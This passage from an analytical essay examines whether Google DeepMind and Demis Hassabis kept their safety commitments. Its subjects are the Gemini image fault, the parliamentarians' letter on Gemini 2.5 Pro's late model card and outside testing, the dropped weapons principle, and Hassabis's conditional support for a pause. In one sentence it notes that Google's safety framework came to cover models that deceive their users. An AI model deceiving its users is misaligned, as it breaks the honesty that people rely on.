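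In February, Google had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people within weeks of launching the feature, because it had produced absurdities such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Ordinary users had found the fault with ordinary requests, which showed how much the testing had missed. Nobody was in danger and Google acted quickly, but it had released the feature first and dealt with its faults afterwards.

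### The parliamentarians' letter

The most serious accusation of a broken promise concerns a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available on 25 March 2025. On 29 August, 63 British parliamentarians from more than ten parties signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). PauseAI is a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, but in this letter it demanded only that Google do what it had said it would.

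Google made this promise in May 2024, not 2023, by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. According to the letter, the commitments required Google to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to be open about the process. Google also had to disclose "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part.

The letter said that Google released the model without a safety report. A "model card", a short document describing a model and its tests, followed about a month later with no substantive detail on external testing. Google would not tell journalists whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. Google had labelled the model "experimental", but the signatories objected that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever its label.

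In response, Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that outside testers, among them the AI Security Institute, had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

If that is right, Google had not skipped outside testing, and the worst reading of the episode is wrong. Google did worse on openness. It refused to say whether governments had taken part and then confirmed it five months after release, which is inconsistent with its promise to disclose how they take part. On the letter's account, Google broke that promise in the spring and partly repaired it in August. A breach of the commitment on testing before deployment is very hard to prove, because the words "as appropriate" left Google to decide when independent evaluators were needed.

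The White House commitments are also relevant, although the letter does not cite them. They required a report on every significant new model in scope, including its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial test results. They set no deadline, so a report that arrives a month after the model's release arguably complies. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and the White House had introduced the commitments by saying that companies must make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public".

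The parliamentarians asked for a definition of deployment that includes any publicly accessible model, a timetable for reports, and the name of every outside tester with the dates of its work. These measures would have closed these gaps without slowing Google much. Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of the signatories, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treat such commitments as optional. A month's delay in publishing a document matters far less than extinction, but it is a fair test of the larger claim. If competition can make a company publish a model card late, it is hard to be confident that it would hold back a model worth billions.

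### The weapons principle

Google's 2018 AI Principles, which predate the AI boom, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. Google DeepMind repeated the list to the British government on 27 October 2023, writing that "we will not design or deploy AI" in those areas.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, ending its ban on certain uses of AI. In their announcement of the change, Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. On the same day, Google DeepMind strengthened its rules on what models might do by themselves. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* reported that the updated Frontier Safety Framework now covered models that deceive their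 users.

TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that when Hassabis joined Google, he personally negotiated a pledge that it would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. By April 2025 the pledge was "no more", and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. TIME had revealed the Israeli sales in 2024, before Google changed its principle on weapons. Those sales did not necessarily breach the principle, because it banned weapons and a general cloud service is not a weapon, but they were hard to reconcile with the pledge.

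Hassabis told the magazine that he had not compromised. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He also thought that the fundamental principle still applied: benefits must substantially outweigh harms. A person can reasonably hold this view, and many people changed their minds about defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine. But a principle that weighs benefits against harms permits anything whose benefits look large enough, whereas the old list had let outsiders know in advance what Google would refuse to do.

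Google withdrew the weapons principle openly, as a company may do with a voluntary policy, rather than breaking it in secret. The difference is small for anyone deciding how much to rely on such policies. The policy that Google DeepMind described to ministers in October 2023 lasted another 15 months. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, an older statement, also mentions public pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Those pledges are narrower than the weapons principle and leave room for much other military work.

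The episode also weakens the argument from influence. Hassabis had unusual power over Google in 2014, when it wanted to buy his company and Facebook had offered more, and he used it to obtain a firm limit. Eleven years later Google had dropped the limit, and he was defending the decision. Whether he had lost the power to keep it or no longer wanted to, a promise that depended on him did not last.

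### Would he have slowed down?

More fundamentally, PauseAI argues that a company racing to build something its leader calls a danger to humanity should stop. Hassabis refused to sign the pause letter in 2023 but moved somewhat closer to this view in 2026. He said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every other major company agreed to one, and his July plan for an American standards body allowed for a coordinated slowdown.

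A conditional offer like this requires nothing of the person making it until the others accept, so it is weak evidence of restraint. It can still be useful, because if the head of every leading laboratory says publicly that he would stop if the rest did, none of them can cite the others' unwillingness as a reason to continue. They would still have to check on one another, so Hassabis's question about who would monitor a pause becomes a practical problem for the standards body rather than an objection to pausing.

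Meanwhile, Google DeepMind continued to rely mainly on its own judgement. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the company's senior leaders, recommends whether a model should go ahead. Google (2026) describes a "multi-layered approach" that combines experts, user feedback and automated systems, and continues after a product's launch. These arrangements may be very good, but outsiders can't tell from them whether caution prevails when waiting would hurt the company, because the people who weigh the risk work for it.

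Google extended its bug bounties, watermarked its images, gave British researchers access to a model and held back Gemini Ultra for two months, so critics overstate their case when they say the warnings constrained nothing. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, and none of it kept Google from competing. The critics' case about speed is stronger. Hassabis hoped the merger would bring faster breakthroughs, and there is no public record of Google DeepMind abandoning a frontier model, or letting a rival get well ahead, because of the dangers he had described.
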